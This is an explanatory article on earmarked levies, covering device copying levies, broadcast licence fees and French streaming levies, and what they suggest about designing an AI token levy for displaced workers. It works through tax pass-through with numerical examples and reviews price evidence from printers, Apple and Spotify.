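# Earmarked levies on digital subscriptions as a model for sharing AI gains

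## How device levies, licence fees and streaming obligations work

An earmarked levy, or hypothecated tax, is a compulsory charge whose proceeds the law reserves for a stated purpose. Many countries fund part of their culture this way. Companies that sell phones and computers pay levies that go to songwriters and authors, households fund public broadcasters, and streaming services pay into film funds or have to spend part of their revenue on local productions. Lawmakers and AI executives now propose a similar charge on AI services to support people who lose their jobs because AI has made their work unnecessary.

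The levy base is what the charge counts or measures, such as devices sold, dwellings or subscription revenue. For AI, the obvious candidate is the token, the small unit of text or data by which AI companies meter and bill the use of their models. The legal payer is the person or company that must pay the levy, but others may bear the cost. A phone importer, for example, can recover the levy from customers through higher prices. Much of the difference between existing schemes is in who collects the money and who receives it.

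These charges differ from ordinary taxes on the same companies because their proceeds are earmarked. Several European countries have a digital services tax on the local revenue of large online platforms, but the money usually goes into the general budget. *The "Netflix Tax"* (Iordache, Raats and Donders, 2022), a comparison of national streaming rules, excluded such taxes because the proceeds do not necessarily support film or television production.

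### Private-copying levies

Copyright normally lets authors decide who may copy their work. Home taping made this impractical, because nobody could find and bill everyone who recorded songs off the radio. Some countries responded by allowing personal copies and putting a levy on recording equipment instead. The earliest schemes date from the 1960s, according to *Private Copying Global Study 2026*, a survey of 196 countries by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and its partners.

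The European Union's 2001 Information Society Directive lets member states permit copying for private, non-commercial use, on condition that rightsholders receive "fair compensation" (Article 5(2)(b)). Rightsholders here include performers, producers and publishers as well as authors. The directive does not prescribe a levy, but *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (Kretschmer, 2011), a study for the UK's Intellectual Property Office, found that 22 of the then 27 member states had chosen one. The United Kingdom and Ireland allowed little private copying beyond recording a broadcast to watch later, while Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg treated the harm as too small to compensate.

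A manufacturer or importer usually pays a fixed amount for each phone, computer or hard disk it puts on the market. The payment goes to a collecting society, which gathers money for many rightsholders and shares it out. The society uses market research into copying habits, rather than tracking individual buyers, to help set the charge and to decide how much should go to music, film, text and images. Some of the money goes to social and cultural purposes, such as artists' pensions, training or music festivals, rather than to individual creators. CISAC reports that more than 20 countries have legislation on this use, and Kretschmer found that the share ranged from nothing to 33%, depending on the country.

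"Fair compensation" gave very little guidance on the rate. In Kretschmer's price survey, the levy on one model of Hewlett-Packard printer ranged from €0.72 to €56 across the countries that charged it. Some countries calculated the amount from memory capacity and others from the price. Collections per head in 2009 ran from €0.02 in Romania to €2.60 in France. Kretschmer concluded that no underlying idea of economic harm could explain the spread, and called the system "deeply irrational". An AI levy would also have to turn a general claim about harm into a number. Researchers can at least survey copying, yet the levy on the same printer still varied seventy-eight-fold, so job losses are unlikely to yield an obvious rate.

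The compensation principle has also limited who can be charged the levy. In *Padawan* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment bought for business use is exempt, because the levy is meant to compensate for private copying. Manufacturers have contested tariffs in several countries on related grounds. If an AI levy were also justified as compensation, a hospital using AI to read scans could similarly argue that it has displaced nobody and should owe nothing.

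Device levies raise modest sums. According to Kretschmer, collections in the EU rose from €172 million in 2001 to €567 million in 2004, stayed around €500 million for several years and fell to €415 million in 2009. CISAC now puts the total at more than €1 billion a year, but that figure covers the surveyed countries worldwide, so comparing it with the older EU totals would overstate the growth. CISAC, which represents the societies that receive the money and campaigns for wider levies, reports that revenue in 2023–2024 was close to its 2007–2010 level after inflation. It estimates the cost at between €1.14 and €3.19 per person per year, depending on how many devices a household buys.

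The money supplements other earnings for most of the creators who receive it, but displaced workers need to replace a wage, which takes far more per person.

Device levies have had to adapt to copying that happens in the cloud rather than on the buyer's own device. In *Austro-Mechana*, a case between an Austrian collecting society and a cloud storage company, the Court of Justice confirmed that copies in the cloud can count as private copies, but it left member states free not to charge the cloud provider. The Netherlands instead added a surcharge to phones, computers and tablets to reflect cloud use, so part of the levy on a Dutch phone is for a service that someone else sells. A charge on AI chips would also use hardware as a rough proxy for how it is used, since a chip's buyer may use it for work that displaces many people or none.

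### Broadcast licence fees

Public broadcasting has a much larger earmarked income, which comes from households. The United Kingdom and Germany once tied the payment to reception equipment but have since moved to different bases.

The UK requires a television licence for certain kinds of viewing, not for owning a television. A household needs one to watch or record live programmes on any channel or online service, and to watch BBC programmes on iPlayer, the broadcaster's on-demand service. Watching a live match on Amazon Prime on a laptop therefore requires a licence, but using a television only for on-demand Netflix films does not. The fee rose to £180 a year on 1 April 2026 and will rise with inflation in April 2027, the last increase before the BBC's charter expires at the end of that year, according to the UK government's *Cost of TV licence fee set for 2026/27*.

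The BBC issues the licences under the name TV Licensing and pays contractors to handle payments, customer service and enforcement. Section 365 of the Communications Act 2003 requires it to pay the revenue, less refunds, into the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, according to TV Licensing's *Financial Information*. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport then pays a matching amount back as a grant, so broadcasters depend on the government to return the money. The BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026) reports net revenue of £3,879 million in 2025/26 and 23.3 million licences in force at the end of the year.

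The collector of a charge on viewing must also work out who is viewing. The BBC uses household statistics and a panel of about 7,000 households, whose viewing an industry body measures, to estimate how many premises need a licence. It measures evasion as the gap between this estimate and the number of licences in force, and the gap was 11.93% in 2025/26. A household that watches nothing that requires a licence can declare this but is not legally required to, so TV Licensing keeps writing to people who may owe nothing.

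Until the end of 2012, Germany charged people who possessed a receiving device. Since 1 January 2013 it has charged by dwelling, and the adults who live in one owe a single contribution between them whether or not they own a television, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The German broadcasting contribution is compatible with EU law* (2018). The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions on public broadcasting fees for primary residences* (2018) explains that Germany made the change because radio and television now arrive on so many kinds of device that effective checks on who had one had become hardly possible. The court also held that people pay for the possibility of using public broadcasting, which exists whether or not they use it. It struck down the charge on second homes because an occupant would be paying twice for the same benefit.

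The court also held that the charge is a fee under the German constitution, not a tax, because the money pays for a service that people can use. This gave the federal states, which are responsible for broadcasting, the power to create it. A charge on AI companies for the benefit of other employers' former workers would be hard to classify as a fee on the same grounds.

The full contribution is €18.36 a month, or about €220 a year. Businesses also pay, an amount that depends on their premises, staff and vehicles. The Beitragsservice, a joint office of the public broadcasters, bills households and businesses directly. According to its *FAQ* (2026), the register held 40.4 million dwellings at the end of 2025, and income for the year was €8,720 million. Its task is easier than the BBC's in one respect, because it can match its accounts against official residence records, as it did across the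 country in 2022. Even so, about 8% of its accounts were in arrears at the end of 2025, and it sent 1.39 million requests for enforcement that year.

Germany's broadcasting contribution stays outside the government's budget. According to the Beitragsservice's *Vorstellung des Jahresberichts 2025* (2026), regional broadcasters receive the contributions from their own areas, and national broadcasters receive a share. The Beitragsservice's *Gesamterträge aus dem Rundfunkbeitrag* shows that about €6,074 million of the 2025 total went to ARD, the network of regional broadcasters, and €2,227 million to ZDF, the second national television channel. Deutschlandradio, the national radio broadcaster, received €255 million, and the state media regulators received €165 million.

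But the states must agree to the rate. KEF (2026), the commission that assesses the broadcasters' financial needs, recommended €18.64 from January 2027. The states had already refused an earlier recommendation of €18.94 and have not adopted this one, so the contribution will stay at €18.36 into 2027. The broadcasters have complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which expects to rule in the first quarter of 2027, according to SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026), a German trade press report.

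Under the German design, an AI levy would charge every household or every business because it could use AI, whether or not it did. Collection would be fairly simple, but a firm that replaced half its staff with AI would pay the same as a similar firm that replaced nobody. The British design ties the charge to use, but leaves doubt about who uses what. AI companies would have less trouble measuring use than the BBC does, because they already count tokens for billing.

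### Streaming levies and investment obligations

Streaming services contribute to culture in two ways, and press reports often call both a "Netflix tax". A levy takes a percentage of the service's revenue and puts it in a public fund, which decides what to support. An investment obligation requires the service to spend a percentage of its revenue on local or European productions. The service chooses the projects and can end up owning a series or having the right to show it.

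Article 13 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, as revised in 2018, requires on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works. Member states may also require financial contributions, through direct investment or payments to national funds, including from services based elsewhere in the EU that target their audiences. Kostovska, Raats and colleagues (2022), in *Investment obligations for VOD providers*, counted 13 member states or regions with such financial obligations for video on demand. Germany, Poland and Romania had a levy, and Italy required direct investment. Spain, Greece and two of Belgium's three language communities let services choose between the two. France, Croatia, Portugal and the Czech Republic used both.

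France charges a levy of 5.15% on what customers there pay for video-on-demand subscriptions, rentals and downloads, up from 2% before 2020. The company that collects the customers' payments is legally liable for the levy, so Netflix, Disney+ and the French service Canal+ all owe it. The companies calculate the amount themselves and declare it on a form attached to their value-added tax return. The tax office keeps a 2.5% collection charge and passes the rest to the Centre national du cinéma et de l'image animée (CNC), the public body that supports French film and television. These details come from *Mission d’information flash sur les taxes sur les services vidéo*, Masséglia's 2026 report to the National Assembly. The levy raised €155.1 million in 2025, up from €73 million in 2020.

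The ten largest payers contributed more than 95% of that money. Collection therefore depends mainly on getting a few large returns right, although the tax office still struggles to identify who is liable, especially among international platforms. The CNC spends about 0.1% of the revenue from its other taxes on administering them, which is partly why Masséglia suggested transferring the streaming levies to it.

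A levy on subscription payments misses services that are free to viewers. France covers those with a separate tax on the advertising revenue of video platforms such as YouTube, also at 5.15%, though platforms that mainly carry users' own videos pay on only 34% of that revenue. The tax raised €45.5 million in 2025. An AI levy on customers' payments would also miss free chatbots funded by advertising.

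A separate decree of June 2021 sets the French investment obligation. As issued, it required subscription services to spend at least 20% of their French revenue on European productions, or at least 25% if they show films within a year of their cinema release. A service with €100 million in French subscriptions would owe about €5 million to the CNC and would have to spend at least €20 million on programmes. The €20 million buys programmes for the service's own subscribers, whereas paying the €5 million gives the company no claim on the CNC's fund. As Masséglia points out, the CNC's taxes finance support for production in general, and the American works on foreign services cannot receive French public money at all.

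Some of that spending would have happened without any rule. Kostovska and colleagues cite a figure of €4 billion for Netflix's spending on European films and shows between 2018 and 2021, when several countries were still writing their obligations. They warn that governments need a proper evaluation, with better data from the services, to avoid overstating the effect of the rules. Independent producers want the rules to let them keep rights in what they make, as well as bring them finance. The streaming companies' trade association complains that the obligations divert resources from programmes to legal and compliance work.

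Applied to AI, a levy would require companies to pay into a fund, and a public body would decide which workers to help and how. An investment obligation would instead require them to spend a share of revenue on retraining or job placement of their own choosing. An obvious way to comply would be to train people to use the company's own products, which the company might well have planned to do anyway. The fund would be more useful to someone who has lost a job and needs to pay the rent, provided it pays out.

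### An AI levy beside the existing models

A token charge would work most like the French streaming levy, with a small number of large companies reporting revenue that they already record. Its purpose would be closer to that of private copying levies, since it would compensate people for a loss. But it would lack a feature of all the cultural schemes, which is that payers benefit from what the recipients produce. Music makes a phone more useful, a German household can watch ZDF, and a streaming service in France sells films that a French industry makes. A company that replaces its clerks with AI gets nothing further from them, so the case for charging it has to rest on the harm done to the clerks or on a general claim that the gains from AI should be shared.

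Displaced workers also have no organisation of their own that could receive and divide the money, whereas collecting societies had members and broadcasters had budgets before the money arrived. The table's last row therefore describes a generic version of the idea and leaves open how the fund would decide who qualifies.

| Model | Levy base | Legal payer | Collector | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
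| Private-copying levy | Devices and storage media sold | Usually the manufacturer or importer | Collecting society | Authors, performers, producers, publishers; in some countries cultural and social funds |
| UK television licence | Premises where people watch live television or iPlayer | Household or business | BBC, through contractors | BBC and the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, by way of a government grant |
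| German broadcasting contribution | Dwellings; for businesses, premises, staff and vehicles | Adult occupants; businesses | Joint office of the broadcasters | Public broadcasters; a small share to media regulators |
| French streaming levy | Customers' payments for video on demand | Company that takes the payments | Tax office | CNC, for film and television support |
| French investment obligation | Service's French revenue | Streaming service | None; the service spends the money itself | Producers, and the service that gains the programmes |
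| Generic AI levy | Tokens, or the price paid for them | AI company or its business customer | Probably the tax authority | Displaced workers, through a public fund |

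## How a levy moves into prices

Netflix pays France's streaming levy, but its subscribers would bear the levy if Netflix raised its French subscription price by the full amount and nobody cancelled. In economics, the incidence of a levy is who ends up poorer because of it once prices and wages have adjusted. Pass-through is a narrower measure, the share of the levy added to the buyer's price.

How the burden of a fixed charge on each sale is split between buyer and seller does not depend on which of them the law names as payer. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) traces this result to Jenkin's work of 1871–72 and shows that it also holds for a monopoly. In an invented example, a streaming service would have 40 million subscribers if it were free, and it loses a million of them for every dollar on its monthly price. At a price of p dollars, its subscribers, in millions,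 number q = 40 − p. If each one costs the service $10 a month to supply, its profit is highest at a price of $25, and 15 million people subscribe.

Suppose the government now charges a levy of $1 a month on each subscription. If the service has to pay it, its most profitable price is $25.50. If subscribers have to pay it, the service earns the most by cutting its price to $24.50, and subscribers still pay $25.50 in total. This holds as long as the service can change its price and subscribers notice the charge.

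### A levy on revenue

A levy on a percentage of revenue works differently from a fixed charge. If the rate is t, the seller keeps a fraction 1 − t of what customers pay, so its profit is (1 − t)pq − cq, where c is the cost of serving one subscriber. Dividing by 1 − t does not change which price is best, and leaves pq − [c/(1 − t)]q. The seller therefore sets its price as if there were no levy and its cost had risen from c to c/(1 − t), which Adachi and Fabinger (2017), in *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition*, call the effective marginal cost. With linear demand, q = a − p, the most profitable price for a single seller is

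p = a/2 + c/(2(1 − t)).

If an extra subscriber costs nothing to serve, the second term is zero and the levy does not affect the price. With a = 40, the price is $20 with or without a 3% levy. Revenue is $400 million a month, and the seller bears the entire $12 million levy. Raising the price would not help the seller, because $20 already brings in the most revenue and the seller keeps 97% of revenue at any price. Kind and Koethenbuerger (2016) reached the same result for ebooks in *Taxation in Digital Media Markets*, and concluded that a cut in value-added tax on ebooks would mostly be a windfall for publishers.

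If each subscriber costs $10 to serve, a 3% levy raises the effective cost to $10.31 and the price from $25 to about $25.15. The seller passes on roughly 20% of the levy, which is about $0.75 per subscriber. The seller's profit falls by $11.2 million a month, about what the government collects, and subscribers lose another $2.3 million. The combined losses exceed the revenue because about 155,000 people cancel who would have paid more than it cost to serve them.

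The effect of a levy on prices depends on its size and on whether it is a fixed amount or a percentage. A fixed charge of 60 cents per subscriber would raise the zero-cost service's price to $20.30, because it adds a cost per subscriber where there was none. A 3% levy that collects the same 60 cents would leave the price at $20. Similarly, a token tax set as a fixed amount per million tokens would tend to raise prices more than one set as a percentage of the bill, at least where sellers have market power. Under perfect competition the two are equivalent.

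### Competition and the shape of demand

If competition has driven the price of a subscription down to its $10 cost, sellers have no margin to absorb a levy. A seller that kept its price at $10 under a 3% levy would receive $9.70 and lose 30 cents on every subscriber. The price has to rise to c/(1 − t), where c is the cost and t is the levy rate. Here that is $10.31, and buyers pay the whole levy.

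Most markets lie between this case and a single seller. Adachi and Fabinger describe the range with an index, θ, which is 0 under perfect competition and 1 for a monopoly. With linear demand, their pricing condition becomes p = (θa + c/(1 − t))/(1 + θ). If three equal companies each decide how many subscribers to serve, θ is one third. The levy then raises the example price from $17.50 to $17.73, and subscribers bear 44% of the levy.

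Even a monopoly can pass on the whole levy if the elasticity of demand is the same at every price. Elasticity is the percentage of customers a seller loses when its price rises by 1%. Along a straight demand line, elasticity rises with the price, so each further increase drives away a larger share of customers, which discourages the seller from raising the price much. If elasticity is constant, the most profitable price is a fixed multiple of cost. With an elasticity of 5/3, the multiple is 2.5, so a cost of $10 gives a price of $25. If the levy raises the effective cost to $10.31, the price rises to $25.77, an increase equal to the levy.

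| Market, with a 3% levy on revenue | Cost per subscriber | Price before | Price after | Levy per subscriber | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single seller, linear demand | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $0.60 | 0% |
| Single seller, linear demand | $10 | $25.00 | $25.15 | $0.75 | 20% |
| Three equal sellers, linear demand | $10 | $17.50 | $17.73 | $0.53 | 44% |
| Single seller, constant elasticity | $10 | $25.00 | $25.77 | $0.77 | 100% |
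| Competitive sellers | $10 | $10.00 | $10.31 | $0.31 | 100% |

Before the levy, the two single sellers that start at $25 can have the same cost, the same 15 million subscribers and, at that price, the same elasticity of 5/3. A tax official with full access to their accounts could not tell which would pass on a fifth of the levy and which would pass on all of it.

The seller also loses profit under full pass-through. The constant-elasticity seller still receives $25 per subscriber after the levy, but it loses 5% of its subscribers and, with them, $11.1 million of monthly profit. The seller with linear demand loses almost exactly the same amount. Subscribers lose $11.3 million under constant elasticity, compared with $2.3 million under linear demand.

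Weyl and Fabinger suggest guessing the shape of demand from how buyers value the product. Demand for niche products that some people value far more than others tends to be closer to constant elasticity. When a product saves every buyer about the same amount of money, demand drops quickly once the price exceeds that amount, so the seller has to absorb more of a levy. By that reasoning, the seller of an AI transcription service that saves every office a similar sum per hour of audio would absorb more of a levy than the seller of an AI research assistant that is worth thousands of dollars to a few specialists and little to anyone else.

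### What AI companies' costs imply

Every answer from an AI model uses computing time, so AI services don't fit the zero-cost case. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that one company spent about $4 billion running its models, on revenue of $6 billion. That is a gross margin of around 30%, compared with 70–80% for typical software businesses.

OpenAI's margin after the cost of running models for paying users rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* quotes a margin of 33% for 2025 after the costs of running OpenAI's models, down from 40% the year before. The lower figure probably includes the cost of people who use ChatGPT for free. The 70% figure is more relevant to the price of a subscription,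 because free users cost the same whether or not another paying customer joins.

For a single seller with linear demand, pass-through is roughly half of cost's share of the price. On the paying-user figures, that implies OpenAI would have passed on about a third of a small revenue levy in January 2024 and about 15% in October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* gives an expected margin of 53% for Anthropic by the end of 2025, which implies about 24%. With several strong rivals, or with constant-elasticity demand, pass-through would be higher, up to the whole levy. If demand fell faster than linearly as the price rose, it would be lower. In theory, pass-through is higher than for a service with no cost per user, but the size of the difference depends mostly on competition and demand, which nobody has measured well for AI.

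Shortages of computing capacity, by contrast, reduce pass-through, the share of the levy that reaches buyers. In a competitive market, pass-through is 1/(1 + εD/εS), where εD is the elasticity of demand and εS that of supply. If suppliers cannot add capacity, εS is zero and the levy does not raise the price, so it comes out of the earnings of whoever owns the scarce chips and data centres. If buyers respond to price twice as strongly as suppliers do, a third of the levy reaches buyers. According to the account that MBI Deep Dives quotes, OpenAI blamed its lower 2025 margin largely on last-minute purchases of more expensive computing power, so it could still expand, but at a rising cost.

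A levy can lower the price of a subscription if the seller also earns advertising income. In Kind and Schjelderup (2024), *Taxation and Multi-Sided Platform Industries*, a newspaper responds to a tax on its cover price by charging readers less if an extra reader brings in more advertising income than they cost to serve. It gives up some taxed income from readers to gain untaxed income from advertisers. If a chatbot subscriber cost $4 a month and brought in $10 of advertising, c in the formula would be −$6, and a 3% levy on subscriptions alone would lower the price from $17.00 to $16.91. The price change is tiny, but a levy that covered only one kind of income would also encourage AI companies to rely more on the other.

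### Business customers and households

Companies account for much AI use, and a higher price raises their costs. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that business buyers get credit for the value-added tax on their purchases but generally not for a digital services tax. The digital services tax therefore stays in the buyer's costs and can build up along a supply chain. If an AI company and a software company that resells its AI each owe a 3% levy on their sales, full pass-through at both stages raises the final price by up to 6.3%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would exempt sales between businesses, partly to prevent this buildup.

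A call centre that pays more for AI can charge its clients more, accept a lower profit or hold down wages. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) found in *Navigating the Amazon* that sellers on Amazon have largely raised their prices to cover the fees that Amazon introduced to recover digital services taxes. Wages could rise or fall, because more expensive AI makes it slightly less attractive to replace the call centre's staff but also makes staff who use AI more expensive to equip. Some of a levy meant for displaced workers could therefore come out of the pay of people who still have their jobs.

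A flat household fee, such as Germany's broadcasting contribution, falls on the household that legally owes it. The fee is not part of a price, so no seller can absorb some of it, and the household cannot pass it on to anyone else. The fee also does not rise with income. At about €220 a year, it takes 1.1% of an income of €20,000 and 0.2% of an income of €100,000 from households that owe the full amount. An AI levy on households would have the same predictable incidence.

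### Whether a levy can fall on platform profits

Governments that tax the revenue of large platforms usually want to reach the companies' profits, and there is a serious argument that they can. *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent* (Cui and Hashimzade, 2019) compares the tax to the royalty a government charges on minerals. Rent here means earnings above what is needed to keep a resource in use. A search company needs French users to earn income from advertisements aimed at them, wherever its servers are, and each additional advertisement costs it almost nothing. Revenue is then close to profit, and France can take a share without changing the price.

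EconoFact's December 2025 policy explainer, *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*, uses Facebook in Britain as an example. If the company already charges the advertising price that earns it the most, say $3 billion a year, a 2% tax costs it $60 million but gives it no reason to change that price. The explainer also quotes Jane Gravelle, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, who takes the opposing view that these are taxes on sales, which sellers generally pass on. The two views rest on different assumptions about cost. Cui and Hashimzade accept that a platform with a significant cost per advertisement will raise its fees.

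The argument also holds only if the company has enough market power to earn more than its costs and already charges its most profitable price. Many AI companies may still be keeping prices low to win customers, and a levy may prompt them to raise prices. A company that absorbs a levy at first may also pass it on later. Meta absorbed digital services taxes for years before it set "location fees" for advertisers from July 2026, according to Michel's *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus*.

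Cui and Hashimzade also require that serving one country not get in the way of serving another, which is a harder condition for AI to meet. A search algorithm meets it, and so does a model as a file, but the chips that run the model do not, because a chip answering a question from Lyon cannot also answer one from Osaka. When chips are scarce, a company that faces a levy in France can give priority to customers elsewhere, and French buyers would then pay more or wait longer. If chips became so plentiful and cheap that an answer cost almost nothing, the condition would hold and the case for a levy on profits would be much stronger. This matters because Cui and Hashimzade propose the tax partly as a way for countries without AI companies to share in the profits of AI that replaces their workers.

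Competition between platforms can also undo the result, as Hebous and colleagues note. Even if prices don't change, a levy on revenue is charged without deducting what the company spent to build its product. A 3% levy takes a tenth of the profit of a company that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, and half the profit of one that keeps 6 cents. A company that is still losing money on research and data centres also owes the levy, and may respond by investing less instead of charging more.

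## Who has paid the existing levies

Where researchers or companies have given figures for prices before and after a charge, buyers have usually paid most of it. In theory, buyers could pay anywhere from almost none of a levy to all of it, depending on the seller's costs, its competitors and the shape of demand. The most careful study covers only one company, Amazon, and the evidence on device levies is much weaker.

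### Phones, printers and music players

For a study funded by the UK's Intellectual Property Office and a public research council, Kretschmer looked up the lowest online prices in 20 countries in April 2011 for two Hewlett-Packard printers, three versions of Apple's iPod Touch music player and three tablet computers. For each product, some of the countries charged a levy and others did not, and the manufacturers confirmed the rates. If buyers pay the levy, prices should be higher where the levy is higher.

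The cheaper printer, the Officejet 4500, doesn't fit that pattern. It cost €68 in Germany, which charged a €12 levy, and the same in the UK and Italy, which charged none.

| Country | Officejet levy | Officejet price | Laser printer levy | Laser printer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €12.00 | €68 | €40.00 | €174 |
| Spain | €7.95 | €69 | €10.00 | €166 |
| Belgium | €4.70 | €89 | €56.54 | €131 |
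| Austria | €3.67 | €68 | €36.85 | €173 |
| Poland | €0.72 | €66 | €1.75 | €129 |
| France | none | €73 | none | €135 |
| Italy | none | €68 | none | €119 |
| Netherlands | none | €70 | none | €141 |
| UK | none | €68 | none | €144 |

The laser printer cost nearly €40 more in Germany and Austria than the average in the four countries without a levy. That is about the size of the levy, so buyers appear to have paid all of it. But the printer also cost about €31 more than that average in Spain, where the levy was only €10, and slightly less than the average in Belgium, where the levy was highest. Belgian shops charged €180 for the same model, so the low online price may have come from a seller abroad that had not paid the levy.

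Kretschmer's summary gives the Officejet's levy as €0.72 to €56, but these prices suggest that the €56 figure belongs to the laser printer. The highest Officejet levy in his tables is €12, about 17 times the lowest.

Kretschmer calculated the correlation across countries between a product's price and the total of its levy and value-added tax (VAT). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.29 for the Officejet, which he called weak, and 0.84 for the 64-gigabyte iPod Touch, which was statistically significant. He concluded that manufacturers or retailers absorbed the levy on printers, while Apple could pass it on to buyers.

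These correlations are poor evidence about levies, because most of the combined charge is VAT. In France, the VAT on the iPod was €55 and the levy was €15. VAT is a percentage of the price, so a higher price for any reason raises the VAT, and the two would be correlated even if taxes had no effect on prices. In the same data, the correlation between price and the levy alone is about −0.2 for the Officejet and about 0.5 for the iPod. Without Sweden, which had the highest iPod price and the highest levy, the iPod correlation falls to about 0.2.

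Even a strong correlation between levies and prices would not show that levies raise prices, because incomes, exchange rates and competition between shops also differ between countries. An iPod cost €406 in Norway and €299 in Germany, though neither country charged a levy on it.

Manufacturers may also set roughly the same price across Europe, which Kretschmer thought was true of many devices outside Scandinavia. If a company spreads the cost of the German levy over all its European customers, British buyers pay part of it, and comparing German and British prices would show no effect even though buyers are paying the levy. A better test would track prices in one country before and after its levy changed, alongside prices in a similar country where the levy stayed the same.

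Kretschmer attributed the low pass-through on printers to strong competition. But in theory, competing sellers with no spare margin have to pass on a charge that all of them owe. Printer manufacturers have another reason to keep prices down, since each printer sold leads to ink sales. Online shopping may matter too, because German shops that add the levy compete with foreign sellers that don't. An AI company that sells cheap subscriptions to win long-term customers is in a similar position to a printer manufacturer.

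Prices soon after a levy begins may also be misleading about who pays it. Apple launched the first iPad on the same day in Germany, France and Italy, where a computer levy might apply, and in the UK, where none did. Kretschmer inferred that manufacturers ignore the levy when they launch a new product and decide later whether to pass it on. A tablet manufacturer he asked supported this reading.

Apple's 2016 price rises in Germany come closer to a proper test of who pays a levy. In late 2015 the German technology industry and copyright owners agreed on levies for phones and tablets. At the start of January Apple raised iPhone prices by €6 and iPad prices by €7, and it told the Associated Press that the levy was the reason (Cooke, 2016, *German private copy deal results in Apple device price hike*). By Apple's account, buyers paid the whole levy.

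The agreement also covered smartphones sold since 2008 and tablets sold since 2012. Manufacturers could not charge past buyers, and a debt for past sales does not raise the cost of making new devices. The payments for those sales therefore probably came out of profits, unless manufacturers had already raised prices in anticipation. The same reasoning applies to any backdated AI levy.

Apple may be unusual, because it sells expensive devices to loyal customers and controls much of its own distribution. A company making cheap phones might have had to absorb the same €6.

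Estimates from interested parties add little. Nokia, which opposed the levies, commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to model the effect of abolishing them across the EU. *Is there a case for copyright levies?* (2011) assumed that manufacturers passed on 75% of the levies to buyers, instead of estimating the share from prices. Oxera calculated that device buyers would gain €375 million a year. That is 75% of the roughly €500 million that collecting societies took in 2009, so the result largely repeats the assumption. Oxera also assumed elasticities of 2 for both phone demand and hardware supply, which would imply a pass-through of only 50% under perfect competition.

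The total gain of €975 million to €1,880 million a year depends even more on assumptions, because the difference between the two figures comes from how fast digital music sales are assumed to grow. Oxera acknowledged in *An economic case for copyright levies?* (2011), a shorter article on the same work, that its results were sensitive to assumptions such as how strongly demand responds to price.

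### Music and video subscriptions

It is easier to trace who pays a levy on a subscription than one on a printer, because the company sets the subscription price itself and rarely changes it. Since January 2024, France has charged music streaming services 1.2% of their revenue. The money goes to the Centre national de la musique (CNM), a public body that supports French music. The charge applies only to revenue above €20 million, according to Enache's article *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?* for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes digital services taxes.

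In March 2024 Spotify announced that it could not absorb the levy and would raise its French prices. Its individual subscription went from €10.99 to €11.12 a month. This is the price expected under full pass-through, because Spotify keeps 98.8% of its revenue after the levy and 10.99/0.988 is 11.12. About 11 of the extra 13 cents cover the levy, and the other 2 cents are VAT on the increase.

The CNM objected that Spotify was blaming the levy for a price rise that seemed in line with its earlier decisions, according to Complete Music Update's *The Centre national de la musique reacts to Spotify's open letter* (2024). The CNM responded the day after Spotify's announcement, which gave no new price. The eventual price of €11.12 supports Spotify's explanation, since a company raising prices for ordinary reasons would be very unlikely to choose that figure.

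The result is clearer than the pricing formulas would have predicted. Spotify says rightsholders and the French government together would receive about two thirds of its revenue, so its largest cost is mostly a share of revenue, not a fixed amount per subscriber. For a single seller with costs like that and linear demand, a small levy on revenue barely changes the most profitable price. Spotify may have been charging less than its most profitable price, in which case the levy gave it an opportunity to raise its price and blame the levy.

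Spotify also said that it had cut its marketing budget for artists and its support for French music festivals. If the levy caused these cuts, some of its cost fell on French musicians, the people it was meant to benefit.

One company's prices don't show what happened across the whole market. Deezer and Apple Music also sell music subscriptions in France. If they kept their prices unchanged, some Spotify customers could have avoided the levy by switching, and Spotify would have lost income that the extra 13 cents did not replace.

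No published study appears to isolate the effect of a video streaming levy or investment obligation on subscription prices. The streaming companies' trade association argues that investment obligations divert money into legal and compliance work, but this does not show that subscribers pay more.

It is hard to tell whether these levies have raised subscription prices, partly because the effects would be small. When France raised its video levy from 2% to 5.15%, passing the full increase on to subscribers would have added about 33 cents to a €10 subscription. Portugal's 1% levy on video subscriptions would add 10 cents. Streaming services often raise their prices by a euro or more at a time, and may do so for several reasons, such as new programmes or sports rights. A levy could determine when a company raises its prices without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

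Investment obligations are even harder to study because the money buys programmes. If a service spends more on French series and then raises its price, the increase may pass on the cost of the obligation or reflect a better catalogue.

Denmark's levy would make a better test because researchers could compare services that pay different rates in the same country at the same time, though few companies are large enough to include. According to Enache, streaming services pay 2%, plus a 3% surcharge if they invest less than 5% of their Danish revenue in Danish content. If services passed the full levy on to subscribers, the price of a €10 subscription would rise by about 20 cents at the lower rate and 53 cents at the higher one.

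### Taxes on platform revenue

The evidence on who pays is clearer for digital services taxes, partly because platforms often show the tax as a separate charge. When France introduced its 3% tax, Amazon raised fees for all sellers on its French site, wherever they were based. Amazon said it expected many of them to pass the cost on to consumers, Tax Notes reported. The Logic (2025) reported that Amazon later added a 3% fee for marketplace sellers in Canada. According to Michel, who opposes these taxes, Google adds surcharges to advertisers' invoices at close to the local tax rates, and Apple has reduced what app developers receive in the UK, France and Italy.

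A surcharge on an invoice does not show who bears the tax. Google sells many of its advertisements by auction, and an advertiser willing to pay £100 for a set of them may bid only £98 if it knows a 2% surcharge will follow. Google then collects the surcharge but receives about £2 less from the auction.

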